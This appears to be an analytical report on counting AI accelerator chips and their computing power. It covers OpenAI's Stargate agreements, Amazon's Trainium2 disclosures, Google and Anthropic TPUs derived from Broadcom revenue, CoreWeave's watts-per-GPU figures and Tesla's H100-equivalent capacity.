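Oracle's agreement began as "up to" 4.5 gigawatts and became firmer between August and October 2025, when Oracle signed contracts for four specific sites. These contracts were still not orders for chips. Abilene's 400,000 GPUs were closer to a firm order than any of these deals, because press reports gave the product, quantity, place and date.

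Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reports a single lease in August 2026 that is larger than the seven earlier US sites combined. The lease gives OpenAI the use of a campus, but somebody must still buy the chips that go into it.

An analyst estimating the current stock can treat all of these agreements the same way and count only the chips that have arrived. The differences matter for forecasts, where a signed site with a building under construction deserves a high probability and the last gigawatts of a letter of intent deserve a low one.

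### Why these gigawatts can't enter today's stock

The Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom agreements add up to 26 gigawatts, about 14 times the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. At Abilene's ratio of roughly 1,240 H100e per megawatt of IT power, 26 gigawatts would be about 32 million H100e. Adding these to the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would have given a total of 52 million, more than two and a half times the real one.

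Epoch AI calculates that the 9 gigawatts at Stargate's US sites could power about 20 million H100 equivalents, as much computing capacity as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Most of the chips for those sites didn't exist yet. Epoch AI expects the sites to be finished in late 2028, except for Abilene and the small Ohio site, which has no completion date.

A gigawatt will also support more computing power in 2028 than it does today. Filling Shackelford's 1.4 gigawatts with the chips at Abilene would give about 1.7 million H100e. Epoch AI projects more than twice that because it expects much more efficient chips by 2028. Between April and July 2026, it lowered its Shackelford projection from 4.2 million to 3.6 million and raised its New Mexico projection from 4.6 million to 5.1 million. These are large revisions for a few months, and the buildings' planned power hardly changed.

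The same gigawatt can also appear in two agreements, a supply deal with a chip maker and a lease with the owner of the data center that will house the chips. OpenAI's announcements don't specify how much the 26 gigawatts of chips overlap with the capacity it has arranged from Oracle, SoftBank and others.

Estimating chip counts from power can go wrong even for completed deliveries. Magouyrk said in September that Oracle had delivered 850 megawatts and more than 300,000 GPUs to all its AI customers since the end of the previous quarter. That is about 2,800 watts per GPU, compared with 2,060 at Abilene. Applying Abilene's ratio to the 850 megawatts would give about 410,000 GPUs, over a third more than the number Oracle gave. The true count could be far enough above 300,000 to explain some of the difference. Customers who supply their own hardware could also explain some of it, if Oracle counts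 their power but not their GPUs.

Customer-supplied and rented chips also make ownership harder to establish. Oracle told investors in December 2025 that some customers would bring their own chips and that some vendors would rent chips to it instead of selling them. Based on 2025 announcements, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips at most Stargate sites, but ownership could change before the chips arrive.

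Multi-year totals are still useful for judging whether a plan is possible. If Oracle kept delivering 850 megawatts a quarter and OpenAI received all of it, 4.5 gigawatts would take a little over five quarters, which suggests the plan is ambitious but possible.

### Britain and Norway

OpenAI also announced Stargate projects outside the United States. In July 2025 it set a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in Norway by the end of 2026. In September it said it would explore using up to 8,000 GPUs in Britain in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 over time. If all the GPUs in both projects were Blackwells, they would total about 330,000 H100e.

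MEED reports that the Stargate partners had halted both projects by June 2026. The correct entry for OpenAI at these sites is therefore zero, although the original announcements with precise numbers are still online. The British announcement used the terms "explore" and "up to", which did not commit OpenAI to anything.

The loss is less than 2% of the world total at the end of 2025, but it would greatly change an estimate for either country. The sites may still be used, because another company can take over a project that OpenAI has left, as Microsoft did with the land beside Abilene.

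### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, press reports described a preliminary agreement with the United States under which the United Arab Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, the largest national number. This was a limit on imports, which comes at an even earlier stage than an order. The two countries also announced a joint campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts.

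*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the campus's first phase was complete in December 2026. The phase consists of two buildings with 200 megawatts, or 4% of the plan. The buildings can hold about 95,000 Blackwell GPUs if the 200 megawatts is IT power, or about 68,000 if it is facility power. Even the higher number is less than a fifth of one year's import ceiling, and a finished building may not yet contain all its chips.

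Nvidia's revenue is another reason to doubt that the Emirates' imports came near the ceiling of 500,000 GPUs in 2025. Sales to national projects, which Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI" without a clear definition, made up 15% of its data center revenue that year. That is about $30 billion, enough for roughly 600,000 Blackwell GPUs with networking. The Emirates would have had to receive most of them to reach the ceiling, but Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main locations of these customers.

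Companies have given far smaller counts for clusters in the UAE. In November 2025, Oracle (2025) announced an Abu Dhabi cluster with more than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, or about 10,000 H100e.

Khazna, a data center developer, announced a large facility in Ajman, also in the UAE, in October 2024. More than two years later, Nagraj still describes the 100-megawatt site as about to be delivered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied Ajman and xAI's Colossus as its two cases and found that company announcements didn't always match the activity visible on the ground.

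Satellite checks have limits here. Computing researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that nobody can see GPUs from space but argues that images are still valuable for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. In hot, dry countries such as the Emirates, operators may also put electrical substations indoors, where analysts used to American sites could miss them.

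National counts also need to be corrected for chips counted under both a country and a company. Governments usually promote sovereign AI projects, but companies own most of them, and many of these companies are neoclouds. A list with rows for both companies and countries, such as the UAE or France, could therefore include the same chips twice.

### Megaspeed and the chips that may have gone to China

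In the cases so far, chips were missing because nobody had delivered them yet. But data centers run by Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, reportedly held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had ordered from Nvidia, and the missing ones may have gone to China in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI cites this as an allegation, one of several reports of smuggling in 2025.

A gap between orders and installed chips isn't proof of smuggling. Abilene had a gap of about 300,000 GPUs at the end of 2025 because the buildings weren't ready. Megaspeed's missing chips could have been in transit, in storage or at a site the inspectors didn't know about. An investigator would need delivery records and serial numbers to tell these cases apart, because the number of chips ordered doesn't show where they went.

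Smuggling changes how chips are divided between countries but not the world total, because Nvidia's revenue includes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for the Nvidia chips that China has bought officially since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, so the smuggled stock could be somewhat smaller than the official one or several times larger.

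Individual cases explain only part of that range. US prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending China Nvidia servers worth at least $500 million, and possibly up to $2.5 billion. At about $40,000 per GPU, that would be 12,500 to 62,500 GPUs.

Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. Most seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. If that is right, smuggling doesn't affect estimates for the largest companies, but it causes errors in estimates for smaller owners, about which analysts have the least information.

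In 2025, Bloomberg examined Chinese filings for data centers that would use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. These filings describe what developers want to build, so they are weaker evidence than orders. Epoch AI's range suggests that enough smuggled chips could have reached China to fill those data centers, but it doesn't show that any went there. If any did, the smuggling estimate already includes them, and adding the 115,000 would count them twice.

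## Amazon and Google: counts of chips they design themselves

Amazon designs Trainium chips through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs and rents them out through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Because there are no outside sales figures for Trainium, Amazon's own statements are the main evidence of how many chips exist.

Amazon publishes some revenue figures for its chips, but an analyst can't get a chip count by dividing them by a price per chip. GeekWire (2026) reported a first figure in February 2026, an annual rate of more than $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton together. But Graviton is an ordinary processor, and the revenue presumably comes from renting chips out rather than selling them. That spring, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the rate would be $50 billion if the chip business sold to AWS and outsiders like an independent company, according to Converge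 Digest (2026).

Amazon's capital spending doesn't help much in estimating its chip count either, because Trainium2, the main version in 2025, is so cheap. SemiAnalysis estimates that each one costs Amazon about $4,000, so an extra million chips would cost about $4 billion, or roughly 2% of what Amazon spent on property and equipment in 2024 and 2025 combined.

### From "hundreds of thousands" to 1.4 million

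Most of Amazon's early chip counts were for Project Rainier, a group of Trainium2 data centers that it built for Anthropic. Later counts covered all Trainium2 chips, and then all of Amazon's AI chips.

| Date | Number | Stage | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description of Rainier | "Hundreds of thousands" | Planned | Rainier |
| October 2025 | Nearly 500,000 | In use | Rainier |
| October 2025 | 1 million by the end of 2025 | Planned | Rainier, or all of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips |
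| February 2026 | More than 500,000 | Operational | Rainier |
| February 2026 | 1.4 million | "Landed" or "deployed" | All Trainium2 chips |
| Spring 2026 | More than 2.1 million in 12 months | "Landed" | All AI chips, more than half of them Trainium |
| October 2026 | One about every 14 seconds | Being installed | All AI chips |

Reports differed on what the target of 1 million chips covered. The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* (2025) described it as the planned size of Rainier. Technology Magazine's *How is Andy Jassy Driving Amazon’s AI and Cloud Expansion?* (2025) described it as the number of chips Anthropic had agreed to use, which could include chips at other sites.

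Amazon hasn't clearly confirmed that it met the target. In its February 2026 results, Amazon (2026) still put Rainier at "500,000+" chips, and Jassy told analysts only that the number would keep rising. Epoch AI estimates that about 714,000 Trainium2 chips were running at Rainier's main campus in Indiana in late December, and about 320,000 at a second site in Mississippi. Together the two sites would just pass a million, but Indiana alone would be almost 30% short.

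The 1.4 million was the first total for Trainium2. Amazon's later figures count chips added over a period and combine several kinds, so they can't simply replace it. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that it had "landed" more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months, more than half of them Trainium. At least 1.05 million were therefore Trainium chips, but many of those were already included in the 1.4 million. In the same sentence, Amazon mentioned more than a million Nvidia GPUs that it planned to deploy starting in 2026, so adding them to the 2.1 million would combine planned chips with delivered ones.

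Amazon's count of 2.1 million chips is hard to reconcile with estimates of its Nvidia purchases. Epoch AI attributes about 9% of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue to Amazon, or roughly $18 billion, which is enough for about 400,000 Blackwell GPUs with networking. If nearly half of the 2.1 million were Nvidia chips, Amazon received more than twice that many. Trainium's share may have been well above half, or Amazon may have included smaller, cheaper GPUs. The count and the revenue estimate also cover periods that differ by a few months, and Nvidia's sales were growing quickly.

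In October 2026, Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That is about 2.25 million a year, only 7% more than the 2.1 million that had landed in the 12 months to the spring. Amazon's computing power probably grew faster than this suggests, because newer chips such as Trainium3 are more powerful.

### What 1.4 million chips would need

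Epoch AI estimates that each Trainium2 needs about 871 watts of IT power. Its peak 8-bit speed is 1,299 trillion operations a second, or 0.66 times an H100's. For the whole fleet:

- 1.4 million × 871 watts = 1.22 gigawatts of IT power
- 1.4 million × 0.66 = 0.92 million H100e

Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus had about 700,000 of these chips at the end of 2025, half of the 1.4 million. They would need about 610 megawatts and supply about 470,000 H100e.

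Amazon had enough power for 1.4 million chips. Futurum Group's *Amazon Q3 FY 2025 Earnings* (2025) reports that AWS added more than 3.8 gigawatts of capacity in 12 months. Epoch AI thinks roughly 1.1 million Trainium2 chips arrived during 2025, which would have used about a quarter of that capacity. Twice as many chips could also have been powered, so this check can't confirm the count. The figure of 871 watts per chip is also uncertain, because Amazon hasn't published official specifications.

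### "Landed" and "deployed"

Amazon wrote in its press release that 1.4 million chips had "landed", but MarketBeat reports that Jassy said on an earnings call the same day that Amazon had "deployed" more than 1.4 million, which suggests more strongly that the chips were operational. Epoch AI treats Amazon's remark that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed" (customers had taken all of it) as evidence that the chips were operational, but notes that it's unclear whether Amazon's figures describe chips delivered or chips deployed.

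The date is ambiguous too. The number appeared outside the quarterly accounts, so it probably describes February 5, 2026, rather than December 31, 2025.

The next table shows how much the wording matters. It assumes that chips arrived at a steady rate of 650,000 every six months, Epoch AI's estimate for late 2025, and took one quarter to start working.

| Meaning of the 1.4 million | Delivered by the end of 2025 | Operational at the end of 2025 |
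|---|---|---|
| Delivered by February 5 | 1.27 million | 0.95 million |
| Operational by February 5 | 1.6 million | 1.27 million |

If "deployed" only meant "delivered", an analyst who took 1.4 million as the number of chips working at the end of 2025 would overestimate it by almost 50%. The working chips would have needed about 0.8 gigawatts instead of 1.2, and supplied about 0.6 million H100e instead of 0.92 million. Epoch AI uses 1.4 million for chips delivered by the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10%, which is reasonable because the date and the wording could shift the number in opposite directions.

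Epoch AI's site estimates support reading the 1.4 million figure as a count of operational chips, not delivered ones. By those estimates, about 1.03 million chips were working at the two Rainier sites alone. If the figure counted delivered chips, at most 0.95 million could have been working across all sites.

However, the site estimates may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites had 750,000 Trainium2 chips by the middle of 2025. Its delivery estimates for all of Amazon also total 750,000 by then, which would leave no chips in transit or at any other site. Amazon said in October 2025 that Rainier had "nearly" 500,000, although it may have been counting only Indiana.

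### Why the first estimate was too high

Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 2.5 million came from the Rainier sites. A later version of the method works like this:

total Trainium2 chips = chips at Rainier ÷ (Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips)

Epoch AI put the first share at 70–85% and the second at 60–90%. Dividing 1.03 million by the midpoints of both ranges (0.775 × 0.75) gives about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's full simulation gave 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

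Amazon's 1.4 million is near the bottom of that interval. If the site estimates are right, Rainier had about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, which requires both shares to be near the top of their ranges. That would leave only about 370,000 chips elsewhere. Amazon also said that Trainium2 handled most of the work on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, so some of that work may have run at Rainier, or Rainier may have had fewer chips than Epoch AI thought.

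A forecast based on manufacturing came closer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley expected the chipmaker TSMC to produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times the 2024 level. Together, these estimates imply just under 1.4 million chips over the two years, though some wouldn't yet have reached a data center.

Epoch AI adopted Amazon's number on March 23, 2026, cutting its estimate by 1.1 million chips, or about 0.7 million H100e. That was nearly 5% of the 15 million H100e it had reported for the whole world in January. One sentence from Amazon changed the global total by more than most announcements about Nvidia chips could.

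The count of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips still leaves out Amazon's other AI chips. Estimates of how many older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips were produced in 2024 range from about 200,000 to 1 million. At the high end, they would add about 70% to the number of chips but only about 20% to the computing power, because each is about 30% as fast as a Trainium2. Epoch AI also left out Trainium3, which had just become available.

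### Google's chips in Broadcom's accounts

Even without a total from Google, analysts have better evidence about TPUs than about Trainium. Google designs the chips with Broadcom, which arranges their production and sells them to Google. Broadcom is a separate listed company that reports its AI revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses that revenue to estimate what Google spent:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
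|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI chip revenue | $12.2 billion | $20 billion |
| Part from custom AI processors (about 65–70%) | $8–8.5 billion | about $13 billion |
| Part from Google | $7–7.5 billion | about $12 billion |

Networking chips make up the rest of Broadcom's AI revenue. To calculate Google's share for 2024, Epoch AI subtracted the $987 million that Meta reported spending with Broadcom. For 2025, it relied partly on estimates that Google accounted for about 90% of the custom processors.

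The next step is the price, which neither company discloses. Epoch AI adds up the cost of a TPU's silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 if the margin is 60%. Epoch AI estimates a margin of 50–65%, which would give prices from $2,000 to about $2,900. Its central price estimate is $4,100 for the TPU v6e and $12,000 for the much more powerful v7. A billion dollars would therefore buy about 244,000 v6e chips or 83,000 v7s, so the count depends heavily on which versions Broadcom was making. Google discloses little about this, and Epoch AI relies on product launch dates and conversations with experts.

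Outside estimates of the v7's price also differ. One research firm put it at $8,000, while The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000. At $8,000, the same revenue corresponds to 50% more chips than at $12,000.

Epoch AI estimates that Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in each of 2024 and 2025. Dividing the spending by these counts gives an average price of about $3,600 per TPU in 2024 and $6,000 in 2025. The rise is plausible, since Google was moving to more expensive TPUs.

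Epoch AI estimates Google's TPUs at 3.73 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 3.07 to 4.55 million. The uncertainty is around 20% in either direction, about twice what Epoch AI suggests for Trainium2. But Broadcom's accounts provide new evidence about TPUs every three months, while Amazon gives Trainium2 numbers only when it chooses to.

This method is getting harder as Broadcom gains customers. Broadcom's AI revenue had reached $8.4 billion a quarter by early 2026, according to Philpot and San Miguel's *The AI ASIC Market, Part 1*. HSBC forecast that Google's share of the custom chips would fall to 78% that year. On $10 billion of custom chip revenue, the difference between 78% and 90% amounts to about 100,000 TPU v7 chips.

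### Anthropic's million TPUs

Anthropic is one of those new customers. In October 2025, it announced that it would use up to a million TPUs. Broadcom later disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU v7s, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke in March 2026 of supplying Anthropic with 1 gigawatt that year. These figures from the buyer and the seller seem to describe parts of the same expansion, but they imply different numbers of chips:

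| Figure | Assumption | Implied number of TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement | "Up to" | No more than 1 million |
| 1 gigawatt in 2026 | 1,700 watts of IT power per chip | about 600,000 |
| $21 billion of orders | $12,000 per chip | 1.75 million |
| $21 billion of orders | $25,000 per chip, in complete racks | 840,000 |

The $12,000 price can't be right for these orders, because at that price Anthropic would get far more chips than the maximum it said it would use. Broadcom must have been selling more than bare chips. *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned online account, describes a first purchase of 400,000 TPUs in finished racks for $10 billion, or $25,000 each. The source is weak, but the price makes sense if it includes servers and networking.

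At $25,000 each, the $21 billion would buy 840,000 TPUs, which would need about 1.4 gigawatts. That fits Tan's figure if Broadcom delivers about 600,000 of them in 2026 and the rest later. If Anthropic instead receives the whole order in 2026 and it needs only 1 gigawatt, the price is about $35,000 per chip. The public figures don't show which explanation is right, but the total is below a million in both cases.

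Tan might also have meant facility power. If so, 1 gigawatt would power only about 420,000 to 490,000 chips, given Epoch AI's usual factors for cooling and other building loads.

*The Fab visualizations* also reports that Anthropic would rent the remaining 600,000 of its million TPUs through Google Cloud. These are separate from the 600,000 that Epoch AI calculates from Broadcom's gigawatt, which Anthropic would buy. Together they would total 1.2 million, more than the announced maximum. If Anthropic buys 840,000, it can rent no more than 160,000 without exceeding that maximum, so the reported split may describe the plan before Anthropic placed its second order.

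### From Google's fleet to Anthropic's

Through 2025, analysts could assign every TPU to Google, even those that Anthropic rented. Epoch AI assumes that Broadcom delivered few or no TPUs to Anthropic that year, because Broadcom's executives had mentioned only orders by December. Some may have arrived in January 2026, since Tan described the year as "off to a very good start". If the gigawatt were spread evenly over 2026, the first quarter would account for 250 megawatts, or about 150,000 chips. Epoch AI treats that as a loose upper limit because deliveries usually start slowly.

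If Anthropic buys about 600,000 TPUs in 2026, it will own 10–20% of that year's production, according to Epoch AI. Each TPU v7 has about 2.3 times an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so the chips would supply about 1.4 million H100 equivalents. Counting all of Broadcom's TPUs as Google's would overstate Google's fleet by that amount, which is more than a quarter of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025.

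Epoch AI links the Broadcom deal to a data center site that the company Fluidstack is developing with Anthropic, and describes the site's ownership structure as complicated.

Analysts may soon have the same problem with Amazon. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Jassy said on the October 2026 earnings call that Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027. If Amazon sells the chips and reports the revenue separately, analysts will finally have a sales figure for some of them. But they will no longer be able to assume that Amazon owns every Trainium chip.

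## CoreWeave and Tesla: counts given to investors

Companies rarely disclose both how many AI chips they run and how much power those chips use. CoreWeave disclosed both when it went public in March 2025, and analysts can use the two numbers to estimate how many chips other companies have. Tesla has also given investors a figure for its AI computing power, but with too little detail for outsiders to check it.

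### 1,472 watts per chip

The figures for 2022 to 2024 below come from CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, the final version of its S-1 registration statement. Most are minimums, such as "more than 250,000 GPUs". The 2025 figures come from CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*.

| End of year | Data centers | GPUs running | Active power | Watts per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 |
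| 2023 | 10 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 |
| 2024 | 32 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 |
| 2025 | 43 | – | 850 MW | – |

CoreWeave described these GPUs as "running", so analysts don't need to subtract chips that were waiting for installation.

The average of 1,440 watts for 2024 includes some of the older, weaker chips that CoreWeave had in 2022. To get a figure for H100s and H200s alone, Epoch AI divides the power CoreWeave added during 2024 by the GPUs it added:

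(360 − 70) MW ÷ (250,000 − 53,000) GPUs = 290 MW ÷ 197,000 GPUs = 1,472 watts per GPU

This assumes that CoreWeave retired no GPUs that year and that almost all the new ones were H100s or H200s, which are both rated at 700 watts. The rest of the power goes to the server's other parts, the network and other computing equipment.

The 1,472 watts is within 1.3% of the 1,454 watts that Epoch AI calculates from server specifications (1,275 watts per GPU × 1.14).

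That match is closer than CoreWeave's rounded figures can justify. If the true power was up to 10 megawatts higher than stated in each year, and the GPU count was up to 1,000 higher in 2023 and 10,000 higher in 2024, the result could be from about 1,350 to 1,530 watts. The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds* also reports that the fleet included some GB200s, which need about 2,080 watts each. Fewer than 6,000 of them would explain the whole difference, although Epoch AI believes that CoreWeave didn't deploy any until early 2025.

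The ratio also indicates that by "active power" CoreWeave probably meant IT power, as Epoch AI assumes. If it meant facility power, dividing the ratio by Epoch AI's usual factors of 1.2 to 1.4 would give only 1,050 to 1,230 watts of IT power per GPU, less than the server alone is designed to use.

### Fleets that report only power

An analyst who knows a company's power but not its chip count has to assume a number of watts per chip. At 1,472 watts, one gigawatt of IT power is enough for about 680,000 Hoppers. Dividing by the GPU's own 700 watts would give 1.4 million, more than twice as many. Server specifications are a better guide, but they leave out the power an operator sets aside for storage, networking and spare capacity, which CoreWeave's numbers include.

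OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts is the most important figure that depends on this conversion. Epoch AI used the specification-based figure for power per Hopper in OpenAI's fleet. Using CoreWeave's figure instead would lower the estimate of OpenAI's computing power by less than 1%, so uncertainty about a Hopper's power use matters little for that estimate.

CoreWeave's disclosure can't be used to check the power figures for newer chips. Epoch AI's figures of 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300 come from specifications. The closest figure from a real fleet is about 1,900 watts per GPU, which is what the first GB200 cluster in SpaceX's prospectus works out to. The Hopper figure is the best tested, but it will become less useful as Hoppers make up a shrinking part of most fleets.

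### From 850 megawatts to half a million chips

CoreWeave reported its power every quarter in 2025, but not its GPU count. Epoch AI estimated the count from Nvidia's recent sales mix, as it did for OpenAI, but with a deployment lag that shortened during the year.

| End of quarter, 2025 | Active power | Added in the quarter | Assumed lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 420 MW | 60 MW | 1 quarter |
| June | 470 MW | 50 MW | 1 quarter |
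| September | 590 MW | 120 MW | 0.8 quarters |
| December | 850 MW | 260 MW | 0.4 quarters |

The 490 megawatts added over the year correspond to about 247,000 GPUs, or an average of 1,980 watts each. That average implies that roughly three-quarters of the new chips were Blackwells. Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025 is about 497,000 GPUs, equal to 781,000 H100e. The number of GPUs doubled in a year, and their computing power roughly tripled.

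The mix of new chips can't change the chip count very much. CoreWeave would have added 333,000 GPUs if all of them had been Hoppers and 217,000 if all had been B300s, so its fleet was probably between about 470,000 and 580,000 GPUs.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the GPUs added in 2025 is much narrower, at 237,000 to 258,000. It allows for uncertainty about Nvidia's sales, the lag and the power used by Blackwells, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave bought an unusual mix of chips. CoreWeave advertises that it gets new Nvidia chips before most competitors. If it had added only Blackwells, split evenly by power between B200s and B300s, it would have added about 226,000 GPUs, which is below the interval. Those GPUs' computing power would have been about 570,000 H100e, which is above Epoch AI's range of 508,000 to 556,000.

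A list of announced clusters can leave out most of a company's fleet. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026) lists two CoreWeave clusters, one with 42,000 H200s and one with 8,192 GB300s. Together they account for only about a tenth of the GPUs that Epoch AI estimates CoreWeave was running at the end of 2025.

### The revenue check

Epoch AI tested its estimate by calculating how much revenue CoreWeave's chips should have produced. It assumed that Hoppers rented for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and that the chips were rented 80% of the time. This gave $4.93 billion for 2025. CoreWeave reported $5.13 billion, 4% more.

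This supports the general size of the fleet, but it is a weak test of the number of chips added in 2025. About $3.5 billion of the predicted revenue comes from the 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had already disclosed. The chips installed in the last quarter account for only about 6%, because on average they were running for half of that quarter. If Epoch AI's count of those chips were wrong by a fifth, the predicted revenue would change by just over 1%.

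The rental assumptions are also uncertain. Most of CoreWeave's customers sign "take-or-pay" contracts, which require them to pay for a minimum amount of capacity even if they don't use it. If customers had paid for every hour at Epoch AI's prices, they would have paid about $6.2 billion, 20% more than CoreWeave received. Lower prices could offset that difference, so the check tests price, paid hours and chip count only in combination.

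Epoch AI's other check no longer works. It calculated the H100e per megawatt at the Stargate site in Abilene, which it then thought had 510,000 H100e and 590 megawatts of IT power. Applying that ratio to CoreWeave's 850 megawatts gave 734,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 781,000. Epoch AI has since revised the Abilene figures, and the new ratio of about 1,240 H100e per megawatt would give CoreWeave more than a million H100e. The two ratios shouldn't match anyway, because Abilene uses Blackwells and more than half of CoreWeave's GPUs were still Hoppers.

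### Three months or a few weeks

CoreWeave said in its prospectus that it "typically" took three months to install a system after buying it. It usually ordered systems only after a customer had signed a contract for them, so it had little reason to stockpile chips. But chips ordered for a specific customer can still arrive before the building is ready.

SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave's stock wavers on data center delay and lower revenue forecast* (2025) reported in November that an outside developer was behind schedule on an important data center. In February 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told analysts that the company had delivered the affected projects ahead of its revised expectations, according to a transcript from MarketBeat. Epoch AI also quotes management as saying that CoreWeave deployed more than 50,000 Blackwell GPUs "within weeks" once the data center space was available.

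CoreWeave counted the three months from the purchase of the system, but counted the "weeks" from the day it could use the building. Some of the 50,000 chips may have spent months in storage before that day. The statement is good evidence that CoreWeave installs chips quickly, but weaker evidence that it had only recently bought them.

Epoch AI relied partly on this statement when it shortened the lag to about five weeks, which affects its estimate of the chips CoreWeave owned but hadn't installed. With a five-week lag, CoreWeave would already have bought about 40% of the chips it planned to install in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI puts CoreWeave's total stock at about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e, so 92% of its computing power was working. The comparable figures for Google and Meta are 69% and 74%.

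Epoch AI also gives 79,000 as the number of GPUs in inventory, but adding that to 497,000 gives 576,000, which doesn't match its own total. The 79,000 is probably all the GPUs that CoreWeave was expected to install in the first quarter. Epoch AI projected that the company would add 145 to 200 megawatts, and the midpoint is enough for about 79,000 Blackwells. Forty percent of them would be 32,000, which would bring the total to 529,000, within Epoch AI's interval of 507,000 to 534,000. If CoreWeave had bought its chips a full quarter in advance, 576,000 would be about right.

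### No new chip count

A GPU count from CoreWeave for the end of 2025 would test all of this, but the company seems to have stopped disclosing one. Its annual report repeats the prospectus's history of its data centers and their power almost word for word, but leaves out the number of GPUs.

Even CoreWeave's older GPU counts became less clear when the company repeated them. In a written statement to the US Senate in May 2025, CoreWeave (2025) said it had 17,000 GPUs "by 2023" and 53,000 "by 2024". These are the totals for the end of 2022 and the end of 2023. A reader who took 17,000 as the total for the end of 2023 would understate the fleet by two-thirds.

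Power figures for 2026 allow a partial test of Epoch AI's projection. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's active power grew by nearly 500 megawatts in the second quarter and reached 1.5 gigawatts. CoreWeave therefore had slightly more than 1 gigawatt at the end of March, so it added at least 150 megawatts in the first quarter, which is consistent with the projection.

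If CoreWeave used all 650 megawatts added in the first half of the year for Blackwells, it had about 800,000 GPUs by the end of June. At Epoch AI's rental prices, those GPUs would bring in about $3.7 billion a quarter. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion. The match is partly luck, since the calculation leaves out any chips added during the third quarter and the rise in rental prices earlier in the year.

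CoreWeave also reports "contracted" power, which includes data centers that aren't ready yet. Contracted power was 3.1 gigawatts at the end of 2025, more than three times the active power. An analyst who converted contracted power into chips would count more than a million GPUs that CoreWeave didn't have.

CoreWeave's size helps in estimating the size of other neoclouds, which disclose much less. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that refers to computing power, those 15 companies had less than about 850,000 H100e between them at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI can't assign about a quarter of the computing power from Nvidia chips, more than 3 million H100e, to particular owners. Most of that must therefore belong to smaller neoclouds, companies outside those regions, or businesses that aren't neoclouds.

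### Tesla's 120,000 H100-equivalents

In a 2025 investor presentation, Tesla reported AI training capacity of 120,000 H100e at the end of September. Epoch AI accepts the number as stated, although Tesla didn't explain how it converted its chips. Epoch AI also interprets "training" as covering all of Tesla's research and development. The figure excludes the computers in Tesla's cars, which run its driving software on chips Tesla designed.

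The missing conversion method matters only for chips other than Hoppers, since an H100 or H200 counts as one H100e by peak speed. Tesla's largest known cluster, Cortex in Texas, is mostly or entirely Hoppers. The State of AI Report uses Tesla's reports to shareholders to list Cortex at about 66,000 H100e, which leaves about 54,000 H100e elsewhere.

Those 54,000 could include Blackwells, and companies don't all convert Blackwells to H100 equivalents in the same way. Epoch AI counts each one as about 2.5 H100s, but CoreWeave, citing Nvidia, told the Senate that training performance had increased fourfold from Hopper to Grace Blackwell. If all the chips outside Cortex were Blackwells and Tesla had counted each as four H100s, Epoch AI's method would reduce Tesla's total by 17%, to about 100,000 H100e. Even in this extreme case, the difference would be only 0.1% of the world's stock.

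### Forecasts for H100s and Dojo

Tesla's earlier figures were partly forecasts. On an earnings call in April 2024, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said about 35,000 H100s were working and that he expected roughly 85,000 by the end of the year. In January 2025, Tesla told shareholders that it had finished deploying about 50,000 H100s at Cortex.

Tesla had exactly the 85,000 that Musk had forecast if the original 35,000 were at other sites and still running, but fewer if it had moved some of them to Cortex. The later total of 120,000 makes the full 85,000 more likely, because the 54,000 H100e outside Cortex could include all of the original 35,000.

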